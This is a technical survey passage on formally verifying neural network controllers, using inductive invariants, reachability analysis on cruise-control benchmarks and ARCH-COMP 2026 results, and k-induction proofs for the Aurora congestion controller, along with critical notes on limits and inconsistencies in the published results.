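The point may never enter that box on a run from the start region. Even if it does, its next position may be safe, because the candidate stops 0.03 short of the safe region's edge on three sides and 0.01 short at the bottom. A smaller or differently shaped candidate might work, but Zhou and Tripakis tested only one rectangle.

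Zhou and Tripakis also ran two reachability tools, NNV and JuliaReach, on all nine networks for the deterministic maze. Both covered 50 steps within a few seconds. JuliaReach does not directly support systems that move in discrete steps, so they gave it an equivalent model with continuous motion between decisions.

Both tools proved that the 2×128 network stays safe for 50 steps, but there is no proof that it stays safe for all time. Zhou and Tripakis write that their own tool verified safety in every scenario, but it did not do so for this network.

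The reachability tools failed on other networks, NNV on the 2×40 and 2×512 networks and JuliaReach on the 2×512 and 2×1024 networks. In each case, the computed set extended beyond the safe region. The inductive proofs show that none of these three networks ever takes the point out of the safe region, so all four failures came from over-approximation.

Zhou and Tripakis attribute the difference to the inductive method being exact. Its output bounds are also approximate, but when they are too loose to decide a box, the algorithm splits the box and tries again. In a step-by-step reachability computation, any excess in one set carries into the next step. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on automated drug dosing, gives this build-up of errors as the reason that tools such as NNV cannot provide unbounded guarantees. This does not hold for reachability analysis in general, because the computed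 sets sometimes stop growing, as they did in the earlier example with a single number as memory.

### Where the method stops

Cutting a box in half along every dimension produces 4 boxes in the two-dimensional maze, but 64 in a six-dimensional system. If a controller's memory held 32 numbers, halving a box along each of them would produce more than four billion boxes. Cutting fewer dimensions at a time would produce fewer boxes, but the method would then have to work out which cuts matter.

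Zhou and Tripakis assume a network without memory, so their published algorithm does not cover recurrent controllers. A person must also propose the candidate invariant. A rectangle slightly smaller than the safe region is an obvious guess for a position in the plane, but there is no such obvious guess for a hidden state.

The algorithm may also never finish, although it always did in these experiments. Suppose that near the candidate's right edge, x = 0.95, the network outputs a = 5(0.95 − x), which slows the point down so that it never crosses the edge. But on a box from x = 0.95 − w to x = 0.95, the output ranges from 0 to 5w, and combining the largest x with the largest a gives x′ = 0.95 + 0.5w, which is past the edge. However small w becomes, the box next to the edge neither passes nor refutes the candidate, so the algorithm keeps splitting it.

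In a non-deterministic environment, the algorithm may also run forever on a candidate that is not inductive. A single successor outside the candidate breaks the induction step, but the refutation test requires every successor to be outside. If a full move from a state leaves the candidate but a half-length move stays inside, the test never succeeds at that state.

### Generating the candidate automatically

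Zhou and Tripakis listed automatic discovery of the invariant as future work in the slides for their talk. Song and colleagues have since done this for fixed, memoryless controllers. A box is often the wrong shape for an invariant, so they fix a cube in a new coordinate system and train an invertible neural network to translate between the new coordinates and the original ones. The cube then corresponds to a curved region of the original state space.

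The training is meant to find coordinates in which the closed loop keeps the cube's points inside the cube. It samples points from the interior and the boundary, searches for points that escape as far as possible, and follows each point for three steps. The loss penalises any point that leaves a slightly smaller cube. Training covers only finitely many points, so it doesn't prove that the cube is invariant. α,β-CROWN proves this afterwards by checking that one step of the closed loop maps the whole cube into itself.

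Song and colleagues tested the method on 20 controllers for a pendulum (two dimensions), 20 for a pole balanced on a cart (four dimensions) and 5 for a simplified aircraft that takes off vertically (six dimensions). The method found a proven invariant set for each of the 45 controllers. An adapted version of an earlier method found none, but the earlier method normally adjusts the controller during the search, and Song and colleagues had to switch this off.

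The aircraft results show the difficulty of working in six dimensions. The invariant sets had between 0.016% and 0.025% of the volume that experts had asked for. Yet they were about as wide as requested in some dimensions, which suggests that they were thin and lay at an angle to the axes. A box around one of these sets would consist almost entirely of states outside the set, so a hand-written box like the one for the maze would probably have been a poor candidate.

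The method also solves a somewhat different problem from the one in the maze. Zhou and Tripakis began with a start box and a safe region, and the candidate had to contain the box and stay within the region. Song and colleagues' method can steer the search towards a preferred centre and size, but its final check establishes only the induction step. A user still has to confirm that the set contains no unsafe states. The guarantee also covers only runs that start inside the set, so it may not cover the whole intended start region.

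Some methods avoid the search by choosing the controller and the invariant together. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, train a network so that it has a certified invariant with flat sides. This does not help a regulator who has to assess a finished controller. Another approach, VerSAILLE, which *Vancomycert* describes, begins with a proof about the physical system that establishes which actions are safe in each state. Any network that takes only those actions is guaranteed to stay safe for all time. Someone still has to produce the proof, but it does not depend on the network's weights.

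Reachability analysis can also supply the invariant, and it takes the start region into account from the beginning. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) computes boxes of reachable states one step at a time. The search ends with an inductive invariant if all the boxes for one step lie inside those for the step before. The controllers divide the state space into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each, so the analysis never has to bound a network's output over a region. When the boxes reach an unsafe state, the method looks for an earlier step at which a different action would have kept the system safe, and changes the controller there. Because the boxes are over-approximations, the method may change a controller that was already safe.

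## Reachable sets for adaptive cruise control, in bounded and unbounded time

Most neural controllers can output a slightly different action in every state, so a reachability tool has to bound the network's output over a set of states at each step. Adaptive cruise control is a standard test of how well tools do this. In this test, a car, usually called ego, has to keep its distance from a lead car that suddenly brakes.

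Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the version that tool developers use in ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition. The state consists of six numbers, the position x, speed v and acceleration a of each car. Both cars follow the equations

ẋ = v,  v̇ = a,  ȧ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²,

where a dot marks a rate of change, c is the acceleration that the car's driver or controller asks for, and the last term is air drag. The lead car asks for c = −2 throughout. Ego's network has five layers of 20 units and chooses a new c every 0.1 seconds, based on its own speed, the distance, the relative speed and two fixed settings.

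| | Position (m) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead car at the start | 90 to 110 | 32 to 32.2 |
| Ego at the start | 10 to 11 | 30 to 30.2 |

For five seconds, the distance must stay at or above 10 + 1.4v metres, where v is the ego car's speed. At the start, the distance is between 79 and 100 metres, and the required distance is about 52 metres.

### One control period

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, describe the loop that most tools run:

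1. Enclose the possible states at the start of the control period in a set X.
2. Bound the network's output over X. This gives a range U of possible commands.
3. Push X through the vehicle's equations for 0.1 seconds, with c held at any value in U. This gives a flowpipe, a set that covers every moment of the period, and a set of possible states at its end.
4. Check the flowpipe for unsafe states, and use the end set as the next X.

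Suppose, for illustration, that the network's output in the first period lies between −1 and 0.5. Ego's acceleration starts at 0, so after 0.1 seconds it lies between −0.19 and 0.08. Ego's speed has changed by at most 0.01 m/s, and its position is between 13.0 and 14.0 metres. The lead car is between 93.2 and 113.2 metres, so the distance between them is between about 79.2 and 100.2 metres. Covering five seconds takes 50 rounds of this loop.

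Each round over-approximates the reachable set, because no algorithm can compute the exact set for nonlinear equations in general. The excess carries over to the next round.

### How the error grows

Let e be the difference between the actual distance and the target distance, in metres. Suppose the controller removes half of this difference at each step, so that

u = −0.5e,  e′ = e + u.

If e starts between −1 and 1, the next e is between −0.5 and 0.5. But a tool that stores only ranges finds that u is between −0.5 and 0.5 and adds the two ranges, which gives −1.5 to 1.5. This range includes the case where the distance is one metre too long and the controller lengthens it further, which this controller never does. The computed range grows by half at each step, while the true range halves. After ten steps, the true range is about ±0.001 and the computed range is about ±58.

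*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) calls this the dependency problem. The same problem made plain interval bounds too loose for the difference between two identical ReLU units.

Dropping the relation between two state variables causes a similar error. Suppose the distance and the relative speed oscillate around their targets, and in suitable units each step rotates the state by 45 degrees around the origin. Both values start between −1 and 1, so the starting set is a square. After one step, the true set is the same square standing on a corner, and it extends to 1.41 in each direction. The smallest upright box around it has twice its area. In the next step, the tool rotates this larger box and encloses the result in a still larger one. After eight steps, the true square is back where it started,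 but the computed box is 16 times as wide as that square, a growth called the wrapping effect.

### Choosing a shape for the sets

Tools reduce both errors by storing sets in shapes that keep some of the relations between variables.

| Shape | What the tool stores | What it keeps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | A lower and an upper bound for each variable | Ranges only | Very cheap, but suffers most from wrapping |
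| Zonotope | A centre plus a weighted sum of symbols, each between −1 and 1 | Linear relations between variables | The number of symbols grows |
| Star set | The same kind of sum, with linear inequalities on the symbols | Linear relations and the cuts made by ReLU units | Finding a bound takes a linear program, and exact analysis can split one set into many |
| Taylor model | A polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an error interval | How each state depends on its starting state, including curved dependence | Polynomials with many terms |

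Zonotopes give exact results in both examples. In the first, the tool stores e as the symbol s and u as −0.5s, so e + u is 0.5s. In the second, it rotates the square by multiplying the weights by a matrix. This works only if the tool keeps the same s in both expressions. Trapiello and colleagues point out that many tools use separate programs for the network and the vehicle, and lose this connection when passing sets between them.

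A ReLU unit is not linear, so a zonotope needs a new symbol for the error at each undecided unit. With 100 units and 50 control periods, there could be thousands of symbols. Tools limit the number by merging the least important symbols into new ones, which again discards some of the relations. Star sets handle ReLU units better because an inequality can cut a set exactly where a unit switches on. Hybrid zonotopes instead add symbols that take only two values, and researchers have also used them for recurrent controllers.

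A Taylor model of a function f is a polynomial p and an interval I such that f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in a given range. For x between −0.1 and 0.1, for example, sin x is within 0.0002 of x, so the polynomial x and the interval from −0.0002 to 0.0002 form a Taylor model of the sine. POLAR-Express passes Taylor models through the network layer by layer, which preserves the dependence on the starting state through both the network and the vehicle. In their own comparison with six other tools, Wang and colleagues found POLAR-Express the fastest and most precise.

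More detailed shapes can take too long to compute. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, compared zonotopes with polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of symbols and so can have curved sides. On a small oscillating system, the fixed-step version took 34 seconds with zonotopes and 202 with polynomial zonotopes. With one more dimension, the times rose to 146 and 1,574 seconds, and with two more, only the plain zonotopes finished within two hours. The final sets differed little in size.

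The vehicle model can affect analysis time as much as the network does. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues analysed cruise control with the same neural controller and three models of the cars. The analysis took 14.9 seconds with the original equations, 0.86 seconds with a linear model learned from simulations and 999 seconds with a nonlinear learned model. The controller was safe under all three models.

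Reachability analysis can also work backwards from the unsafe states. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that forward analysis suits a given worst-case start, whereas backward analysis finds the states from which safety is guaranteed. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) computes a function whose sign shows whether a state can lead to failure before a fixed deadline. This avoids choosing a set shape, but solvers usually compute such functions on a grid, which becomes too large beyond a handful of dimensions.

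### Splitting the starting set

Cutting the starting set into pieces and analysing each one separately also improves precision. In the first example, cutting the range from −1 to 1 in half reduces the computed range after one step from ±1.5 to ±1. With 20 pieces it is ±0.55, close to the true ±0.5. But the computed width of each piece grows by 50% at every step, reaching about 58 times the original after ten steps, so longer runs need more pieces.

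Like the number of boxes for the maze, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables, but here only the uncertain variables count. The cruise-control benchmark has four uncertain starting values, so cutting each range into ten gives 10,000 pieces. Each piece can be analyzed independently, so running the analyses in parallel saves time, though the total amount of computation stays the same.

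### The 2026 competition

The four tools in ARCH-COMP 2026 were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. NNV and POLAR-Express did not take part. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, JuliaReach combines zonotopes for the network with Taylor models for the vehicle, and CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models. All four tools ran on the same server. The table gives times in seconds for some of the 12 benchmarks. A plain number means the tool proved the property, and "open" means it neither proved nor refuted it.

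| Benchmark | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Cart on a spring, ReLU controller | 20 s | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 |
| Unicycle | 10 s | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 1 s | open | 67.3 | 824.7 |
| Airplane | 2 s | refuted, 6.8 | refuted, 6.1 | refuted, 1.9 |
| Drone with four rotors | 5 s | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | open |
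| Navigation, standard controller | 6 s | 411.6 | 134.9 | open |
| Navigation, robust controller | 6 s | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | open | open | open |
| Pole on a cart | 10 s | 227.2, smaller start | open | open |

Cruise control is now easy for these tools. The fourth tool, immrax, took only 0.12 seconds, but it modeled the network as reacting continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds. This changes the system being verified and can change the result. For a single pendulum, immrax showed that the controller violates its specification under continuous feedback, while the other three tools proved that it meets the specification under periodic control. For a benchmark on controlling a body's orientation, Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as a refutation in their table but describe it as a proof in their text.

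Some successes depended on splitting the starting set into many pieces. CROWN-Reach split the drone's into 1,024 and took 58 minutes. For the double pendulum, it used 225 pieces and JuliaReach used 72. The two navigation controllers do the same task, but the developers trained the robust one on sets of states instead of single states. This made CORA's proof about 180 times as fast, so a controller's training can affect how long verification takes more than the choice of tool does.

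The cart-pole benchmark is hard to verify partly because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds. Ten seconds take 500 control steps, ten times as many as cruise control, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent steps add to the over-approximation. CORA succeeded only with each starting range reduced to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. JuliaReach could prove the drone's property only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide as required. In the docking benchmark, CORA's simulated runs looked stable while its computed reachable set exploded. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the safety property, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on position.

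A proof can also cover fewer behaviors than the benchmark allows. In an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the pilot may respond to each advisory with any of several accelerations, and the property should hold for all of them. CORA and CROWN-Reach analyzed only pilots who always pick the middle acceleration or always pick the one that brings the aircraft closest together. JuliaReach used only the middle one. Their proofs don't cover a pilot who responds differently from one advisory to the next.

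Progress has slowed on these benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) still reported better results than the year before and speed-ups of up to ten times. In 2026 the tools settled essentially the same cases as in 2025, on the same benchmarks. The main change was that JuliaReach became faster, cutting its double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14. The networks remain small, with at most a thousand units and five hidden layers.

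### Stopping when the sets close

All of these proofs cover at most 40 seconds of simulated time. The cruise-control scenario could not run forever, because its lead car would stop after about 16 seconds and then drive backwards. For unbounded time, *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) uses a simpler scenario in which the lead car drives at a constant 28 m/s. Every 0.1 seconds, the ego car's network makes the car either accelerate or brake at 1 m/s². A state is unsafe if the distance between the cars is zero or less.

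The method computes sets X₀, X₁, X₂, …, where X₀ contains the initial states and each later set contains every successor of the states in the previous set. It stops with a proof of safety if some set Xₖ lies inside the union of the earlier sets and none of the sets contains an unsafe state.

That union, X₀ ∪ … ∪ Xₖ₋₁, is an inductive invariant. It contains the initial states because it contains X₀. A successor of a state in Xᵢ is in Xᵢ₊₁, which is either one of the sets in the union or Xₖ, and Xₖ lies inside the union. So no step leaves the union, and computing k steps is enough for a proof that covers all future steps.

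Whether the sets ever close depends on their shape. Bacci and colleagues use template polyhedra, which are sets with flat faces. The user fixes the direction of each face in advance, and the tool computes how far out it lies. Boxes are template polyhedra whose faces are perpendicular to the axes. Octagons add diagonal faces, which can limit sums and differences of two variables.

Boxes and octagons both fail on cruise control. Boxes lose the relation between the two cars' positions, so the computed distance eventually reaches zero. Octagons keep the distance but also the absolute positions. Because both cars drive forward forever, each new octagon lies further along the road and never falls inside an earlier one.

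The template that works has eight directions, an upper and a lower limit for each of these quantities:

- ego's acceleration
- the lead car's speed
- the difference in speed
- the distance

With no limit on either car's position, a set extends along the whole road, and a later set can fall inside an earlier one. Discarding the absolute positions doesn't weaken the analysis here because neither the network nor the safety property depends on them.

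### Computing the next set with MILP

To place each face of the next polyhedron, the method solves an optimisation problem. Suppose it needs the smallest possible distance after a step in which the network brakes. It minimises the new distance subject to three conditions:

- The old state lies in the current polyhedron.
- The network's output for braking is at least as large as its output for accelerating.
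- The new state follows from the car's equations with a = −1.

The problem encodes the ReLU units with binary variables, which makes it a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). It models the state, the network and the car together, so it pairs each state only with an action the network would choose there. Bacci and colleagues also tried bounding the network separately and using the result as a rule for the car, but this did not prove any of their cases.

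The method needs a finite list of actions because it solves a separate set of problems for each action, with the acceleration fixed at a known constant. The network in the ARCH-COMP benchmark can output any acceleration, so the method as published does not apply to it. Bacci and colleagues left continuous actions and continuous time to future work.

### What the unbounded proofs cover

Bacci and colleagues trained controllers for three tasks by reinforcement learning and allowed 300 seconds for each proof. In one task, the controller must keep a ball bouncing by hitting it downwards. The networks have two hidden layers of 64 units, or 32 for the bouncing ball. The averages in the table include only successful proofs.

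| Task | Set shape | Proved | Average steps until the sets closed | Average number of polyhedra | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | Boxes | 11 of 11 | 237 | 477 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | Octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 411 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact observations | Custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 610 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, noisy observations | Custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 337 | 124 s |
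| Pole on a cart, 0.001 s steps | Custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 18 | 67 s |
| Pole on a cart, 0.02 s steps | Custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 125 | 174 s |

With exact observations, the cruise-control sets closed after an average of 467 steps, or about 47 seconds of driving.

The noise is an error of up to 0.05 in the observed distance and speed. Bacci and colleagues write that only a few controllers stayed safe once they added it, but their results show only that the other 17 were not proved safe. The analysis is inconclusive if a computed set contains an unsafe state or time runs out, so those 17 may or may not be safe.

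The published cruise-control numbers also can't all be right. The lead car starts between 40 and 50 metres and the ego car between 0 and 10 metres, so the gap can be as small as 30 metres. The ego car starts at 36 m/s, which is 8 m/s faster than the lead car, and can brake at only 1 m/s², so the gap shrinks by at least 32 metres before their speeds match. No controller could avoid a crash from that start, yet the paper reports 20 proofs. The proofs probably concern slightly different values, so it's worth checking the code before relying on them.

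Even with corrected values, the unbounded-time proof covers an easier problem than the five-second one. It assumes that the lead car never brakes, and it requires only that the cars don't touch, whereas the ARCH-COMP property requires a safety margin. The cart-pole proofs have a similar limit. Their template includes the pole's angle and angular velocity but not the cart's position, so they show that the pole stays up on an endless track, but not that the cart stays on a finite one.

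### Later work on closing the sets

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) extends the search for invariants to systems without a fixed control period. When the system starts at a position within 10 metres and an angle within 10 degrees of the target, the computed sets shrink towards the middle until the analysis finds an invariant set there.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) verifies controllers that take camera images as input. It divides the state space into rectangular cells and collects every cell that the system might enter, until the collection stops growing or the analysis reaches a step limit. To reduce wrapping, it computes several steps at once before rounding the result to whole cells. It also has to compute the steps in between, because a system that is safe at every fifth step could be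 unsafe at the third.

Training can make a controller's reachable sets easier to prove invariant. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025), the training penalises loose bounds and rewards a set that maps into itself. For one controller, the computed set at step 22 was invariant, which the researchers confirmed by checking that the next set lay inside it. This took only fast bound propagation and no MILP. They also trained two unicycle controllers that behaved almost identically in simulation, and the one trained with the stronger penalty on loose bounds had much tighter computed sets. As with the navigation controllers in the competition, how hard a controller is to verify depends partly on the weights that training produces.

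*Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) keeps the MILP approach and improves its handling of nonlinear equations by replacing each nonlinear function with a polyhedral region that contains its graph. It computes reachable sets for a fixed number of steps and works only with ReLU networks. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) addresses the need to trust the reachability tool itself. It derives formal proofs that a zonotope contains the states described by a Taylor model, and a separate proof checker can then confirm the result.

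*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) proves safety over unbounded time without computing a sequence of reachable sets. It starts, as described earlier, from a proof about the physical system. That proof supplies an inductive invariant, and a network verifier searches the states in the invariant for one where the network takes an action the proof does not allow. The action can be any real number, not just one of a finite set, but the method needs the invariant in advance.

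## k-induction for an Internet congestion controller

Every computer that sends data over the Internet has to choose how fast to send it. If the computers sharing a link send more than it can carry, packets wait in queues or get lost. Aurora, introduced in 2019, is a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning to choose this rate. In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Amir, Schapira and Katz used k-induction to prove how Aurora reacts to good and bad network conditions in runs of any length.

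Their tool, whiRL 2.0, extends whiRL, which uses bounded model checking to search for violations. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues introduced whiRL in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (2021). Both tools send their queries to Marabou, a solver for neural networks.

### A window of measurements as memory

After each decision about the rate, the sender measures three things:

- The latency gradient is how fast packet delays are rising or falling.
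- The latency ratio is the average delay divided by the shortest delay seen so far, so it is at least 1.
- The sending ratio is the rate at which packets leave the sender divided by the rate at which they arrive. It is 1 if nothing is held up or lost, and 2 if packets leave twice as fast as they arrive.

Aurora's network takes 30 numbers as input: the last ten sets of three measurements. It has one hidden layer of 48 ReLU units and a single output. A positive output raises the sending rate, a negative output lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged.

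The neural network has no hidden state, but the window of past measurements gives the controller a memory, so the window is the state of the transition system. At each step, the oldest set of three measurements drops out, the other nine sets shift by one place, and a new set comes in. The transition rule must therefore exclude most pairs of windows, because the previous window fixes 27 of the 30 numbers in the next.

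A made-up controller shows why the encoding must make consecutive windows overlap. Suppose the controller stores only two sending ratios, p and then q, both between 2 and 4, and outputs p − 1.5q. Ratios this high mean heavy losses, so the controller should lower its rate, which requires a negative output. The window p = 4, q = 2 wrongly gives 1. But the next window begins with 2, so its output is 2 − 1.5r, where r is the new measurement. That is at most −1, so the controller lowers its rate one step late. Two wrong outputs in a row would require p to be at least 1.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 4.5, which is out of range. If the encoding left out the overlap, the solver could return the window (4, 2) at every step, and the proof would fail for every k.

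A window of past measurements is an easier kind of memory to verify than the hidden number in the earlier example, which never faded. Each measurement has a known meaning and leaves the window after ten steps.

### What Aurora should do

Eliyahu and colleagues call conditions excellent if all ten latency gradients lie between −0.01 and 0.01, all ten latency ratios lie between 1 and 1.01, and all ten sending ratios equal 1. Poor conditions have the same limits on latency but sending ratios of at least 2. This combination occurs on links with little buffer space, which drop excess packets instead of queueing them. They state four properties:

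1. Under excellent conditions, Aurora eventually changes its rate.
2. Under excellent conditions, Aurora eventually raises its rate.
3. Under poor conditions, Aurora lowers its rate at once.
4. Under poor conditions, Aurora eventually lowers its rate.

Property 3 is a safety property because a single wrong output violates it. The others are liveness properties, and a run violates one only if conditions stay excellent or poor forever and the required output never comes.

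### Searching for a violation and a proof together

Nobody knows in advance whether a property holds, so whiRL 2.0 looks for a violation and a proof in turn, starting with k = 1:

1. Bounded model checking looks for a violation within k steps. For a liveness property, it looks for a run that returns to an earlier state without passing through a good one, since the system could repeat that loop forever.
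2. If there is no such violation, k-induction asks whether k consecutive states, starting anywhere, can all fail to be good. If they can't, the property is proved.
3. If they can, k increases by one and both searches run again, until one succeeds or time runs out.

A state is good if the network gives the required output or if the conditions named in the property don't hold. The k-induction query is

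Next(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ Next(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬Good(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬Good(xₖ).

If no values satisfy it, any k consecutive states of a run include a good one, so no run can avoid good states forever.

For property 2 with k = 2, let mᵢ be the i-th set of measurements and N the network. The two windows overlap, so they contain only 11 different sets, and the query becomes

Excellent(m₁) ∧ … ∧ Excellent(m₁₁) ∧ N(m₁, …, m₁₀) ≤ 0 ∧ N(m₂, …, m₁₁) ≤ 0.

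This gives the solver two copies of the network, with 96 ReLU units in total. Their inputs overlap, so there are 33 distinct inputs instead of 60. At k = 5, there are 240 units and 42 inputs instead of 150.

| Property | Bounded search (Eliyahu and colleagues) | k-induction (Amir and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Excellent: eventually changes | No violation up to k = 10 | – |
| 2. Excellent: eventually raises | Violated at k = 2 | Proved at k = 2 in a few seconds |
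| 3. Poor: lowers at once | Violated at k = 1 | – |
| 4. Poor: eventually lowers | No violation up to k = 8, no answer within 24 hours for k = 9 or 10 | Proved at k = 5 in about 4.5 hours |

For Property 4, k-induction proves more than the bounded search did. The search took hours at k = 7 and k = 8 and still didn't rule out longer loops or endless runs that never repeat a state. The k-induction proof at k = 5 rules out both. It also shows that if 14 sets of measurements in a row are poor, at least one of the five decisions based on them lowers the rate. However, any negative output counts as lowering the rate, however small, and the other four decisions could raise it, so the proof doesn't show that Aurora ends up sending more slowly.

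The two results for property 2 contradict each other. Eliyahu and colleagues found a loop of two states in which conditions are excellent and Aurora keeps lowering its rate until it reaches the minimum. Two such states in a row satisfy the k-induction query for k = 2, so that query can't also be unsatisfiable for the same network and limits. Amir and colleagues say they proved the property as the earlier paper formulated it, and they don't mention the violation.

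They may have used a newly trained network or tighter latency limits, which their appendix writes as ε without the earlier value of 0.01. A mix-up with property 1 is also possible, because they describe their two liveness properties as ones the first tool could not verify, which fits properties 1 and 4. Until someone reruns the published code, the proof of property 4 is safer to cite.

### Every window as a possible start

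Both tools treat every window as an initial state. Eliyahu and colleagues justify this by pointing out that routes change and other senders come and go, so a congestion controller should behave well from any starting point.

Because this choice lets a run start in any state, every counterexample to k-induction is part of a real run of the model. A safety property does not need induction, because it holds exactly when the state space contains no bad state, and a query with one copy of the network can check this. This is why k = 1 was enough to refute property 3.

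Liveness proofs can still fail for every k. If a window holds ten identical sets of measurements, the next set may also be identical, which leaves the window unchanged. If the neural network gives the wrong output for such a window, it can therefore keep giving that output forever. The proof of property 4 thus implies that Aurora lowers its rate at once under any steady poor conditions, and that it can be late only when the measurements vary. The violation of property 3 is consistent with this, since packet loss there was high but fluctuating.

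### Looking for the second-best property

When a property fails, an engineer may want to know how badly it fails. In a talk on the paper, Amir and colleagues describe their invariant search as a search for the "2nd best" behaviour. The user fixes either the inputs or the output, and the tool uses binary search to adjust the limits on the other until the solver's answer changes.

For example, Aurora should never lower its rate under excellent conditions, but it sometimes does. The tool keeps the conditions fixed and checks whether the output can be as low as some number b, lowering b if it can and raising b if it can't. Within a few seconds, this search finds a limit on how sharply Aurora can cut its rate under those conditions.

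The tool can also search for the sending ratios at which Aurora always lowers its rate. Suppose the user sets an upper limit of 18, and Aurora lowers its rate whenever all ten ratios are above 7.5. The search starts from a lower limit of 2, where wrong outputs are possible, and tries 10, 6, 8 and 7. Wrong outputs are possible at 6 and 7 but not at 8 or 10, so the answer is 8. Binary search works because narrowing the range of inputs can remove wrong outputs but never add one. The method is semi-automated because a person has to choose which inputs to vary and which output to require.

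Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until they earned similar rewards, but these searches showed that the copies gave wrong outputs under different conditions. In some copies, wrong outputs occurred only when the highest sending ratio in the window was at least twice the lowest. In others, they depended on the absolute size of the ratios. Controllers with similar training rewards would therefore respond differently to conditions outside the training data.

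### Whether the result is an inductive invariant

Amir and colleagues define an invariant as a division of the states into two sets with no step leading from one to the other, which is an inductive invariant. But the binary search never checks a step, because each query contains one copy of the network and no successor state. The result has the form "for every window in this range, the output lies in that range".

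Such a statement holds in every state, so it is an invariant of any system that uses the network. It is also trivially inductive, because the set of states that satisfy it is the whole state space. This is enough for Aurora, since the properties concern only how the controller responds to its measurements, not how it affects the link.

The shortcut fails for properties about the consequences of actions. Suppose a solver shows that a car's network always brakes when an obstacle is within 30 metres. A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop, so it can obey this rule in every state and still crash. Asking whether a bad state exists doesn't help either, because a model of driving always includes collision states. A safety proof needs a set of states defined by a relation between speed and distance, and a check that no step leaves that set.

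The binary search solves a different, easier problem than finding an inductive invariant, and the range it finds for Aurora is not an inductive invariant. If all ten sending ratios are at least 8, the next one may still be 1, and the window then leaves the range. Eliyahu and colleagues expected that finding an inductive invariant for a controller in a non-deterministic environment would take significant further work.

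### What the results mean for a real network

The model leaves out almost everything about the Internet, including link capacity, queues and other senders. The newest set of measurements can take any values in the permitted ranges, whatever Aurora has just done. Eliyahu and colleagues write that the neural network's output determines the sending rate stored in the newest entry, but none of the three measurements is a sending rate, so this seems to restrict the measurements very little.

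Because the model is so permissive, the proofs cover every kind of link, but a violation may depend on measurements that no link would produce. For example, the latency gradient and the latency ratio describe the same delays, but the transition rule lets them vary independently. Replaying a violation in a network emulator would show whether it can happen.

The violation of property 2 looks realistic, since conditions on an idle link would stay excellent as the sender kept slowing down. The violation of property 3 is harder to judge, because it requires packet loss to fluctuate while delays stay almost constant.

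The experiments also used a modified version of Aurora. The original network had the smooth tanh function in its hidden units, which Marabou could not handle, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU and retrained the network. The new network earned similar rewards, but neither the proofs nor the violations carry over to the original weights. Eliyahu and colleagues add that some of the systems they studied already have hand-written rules that override the network in situations where it may act badly, and that longer or better training might remove violations. For Aurora, longer training did not help. Over the seven training episodes, properties 1 and 4 already held after the first episode, while properties 2 and 3 failed throughout.

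### A video streamer and a job scheduler

The same two papers also study Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of each piece of a streamed video, and DeepRM, which assigns computing jobs to a cluster. Pensieve's runs end when the video does, so a bounded search can cover a short video completely. For videos up to 36 seconds long, Eliyahu and colleagues found runs in which Pensieve requested the lowest resolution for every piece after the first, although the connection could have carried a higher one.

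whiRL 2.0 also proved that Pensieve responds properly to a slow connection. The proof used k = 1 and took about 20 minutes, but it covers less than the description suggests. In the appendix, Amir and colleagues give all eight past download times the same value, which runs from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1. The required behaviour is only that Pensieve doesn't choose the highest resolution. A connection whose speed varies from one piece to the next is outside the proof.

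Eliyahu and colleagues had found cases in which DeepRM tried to start a job when the cluster was full, instead of waiting. Amir and colleagues removed all restrictions on the inputs that describe how busy the cluster is. Within seconds, the solver proved that whenever the queue holds five identical jobs, small or large, DeepRM prefers starting the second job to waiting, however busy the cluster is. The earlier violations were therefore typical of its behaviour, and an engineer who corrected only those cases would have missed the cause.

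### Later work on the same controllers

Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, also analyze Aurora and Pensieve, using a tool called diffRL. They object that whiRL and similar tools check only "point properties", which cover the surroundings of a few situations picked by an expert. This criticism fits the Pensieve proof well but is less fair to Aurora's properties 3 and 4, which cover every combination of sending ratios from 2 upwards, although only when latency is nearly constant.

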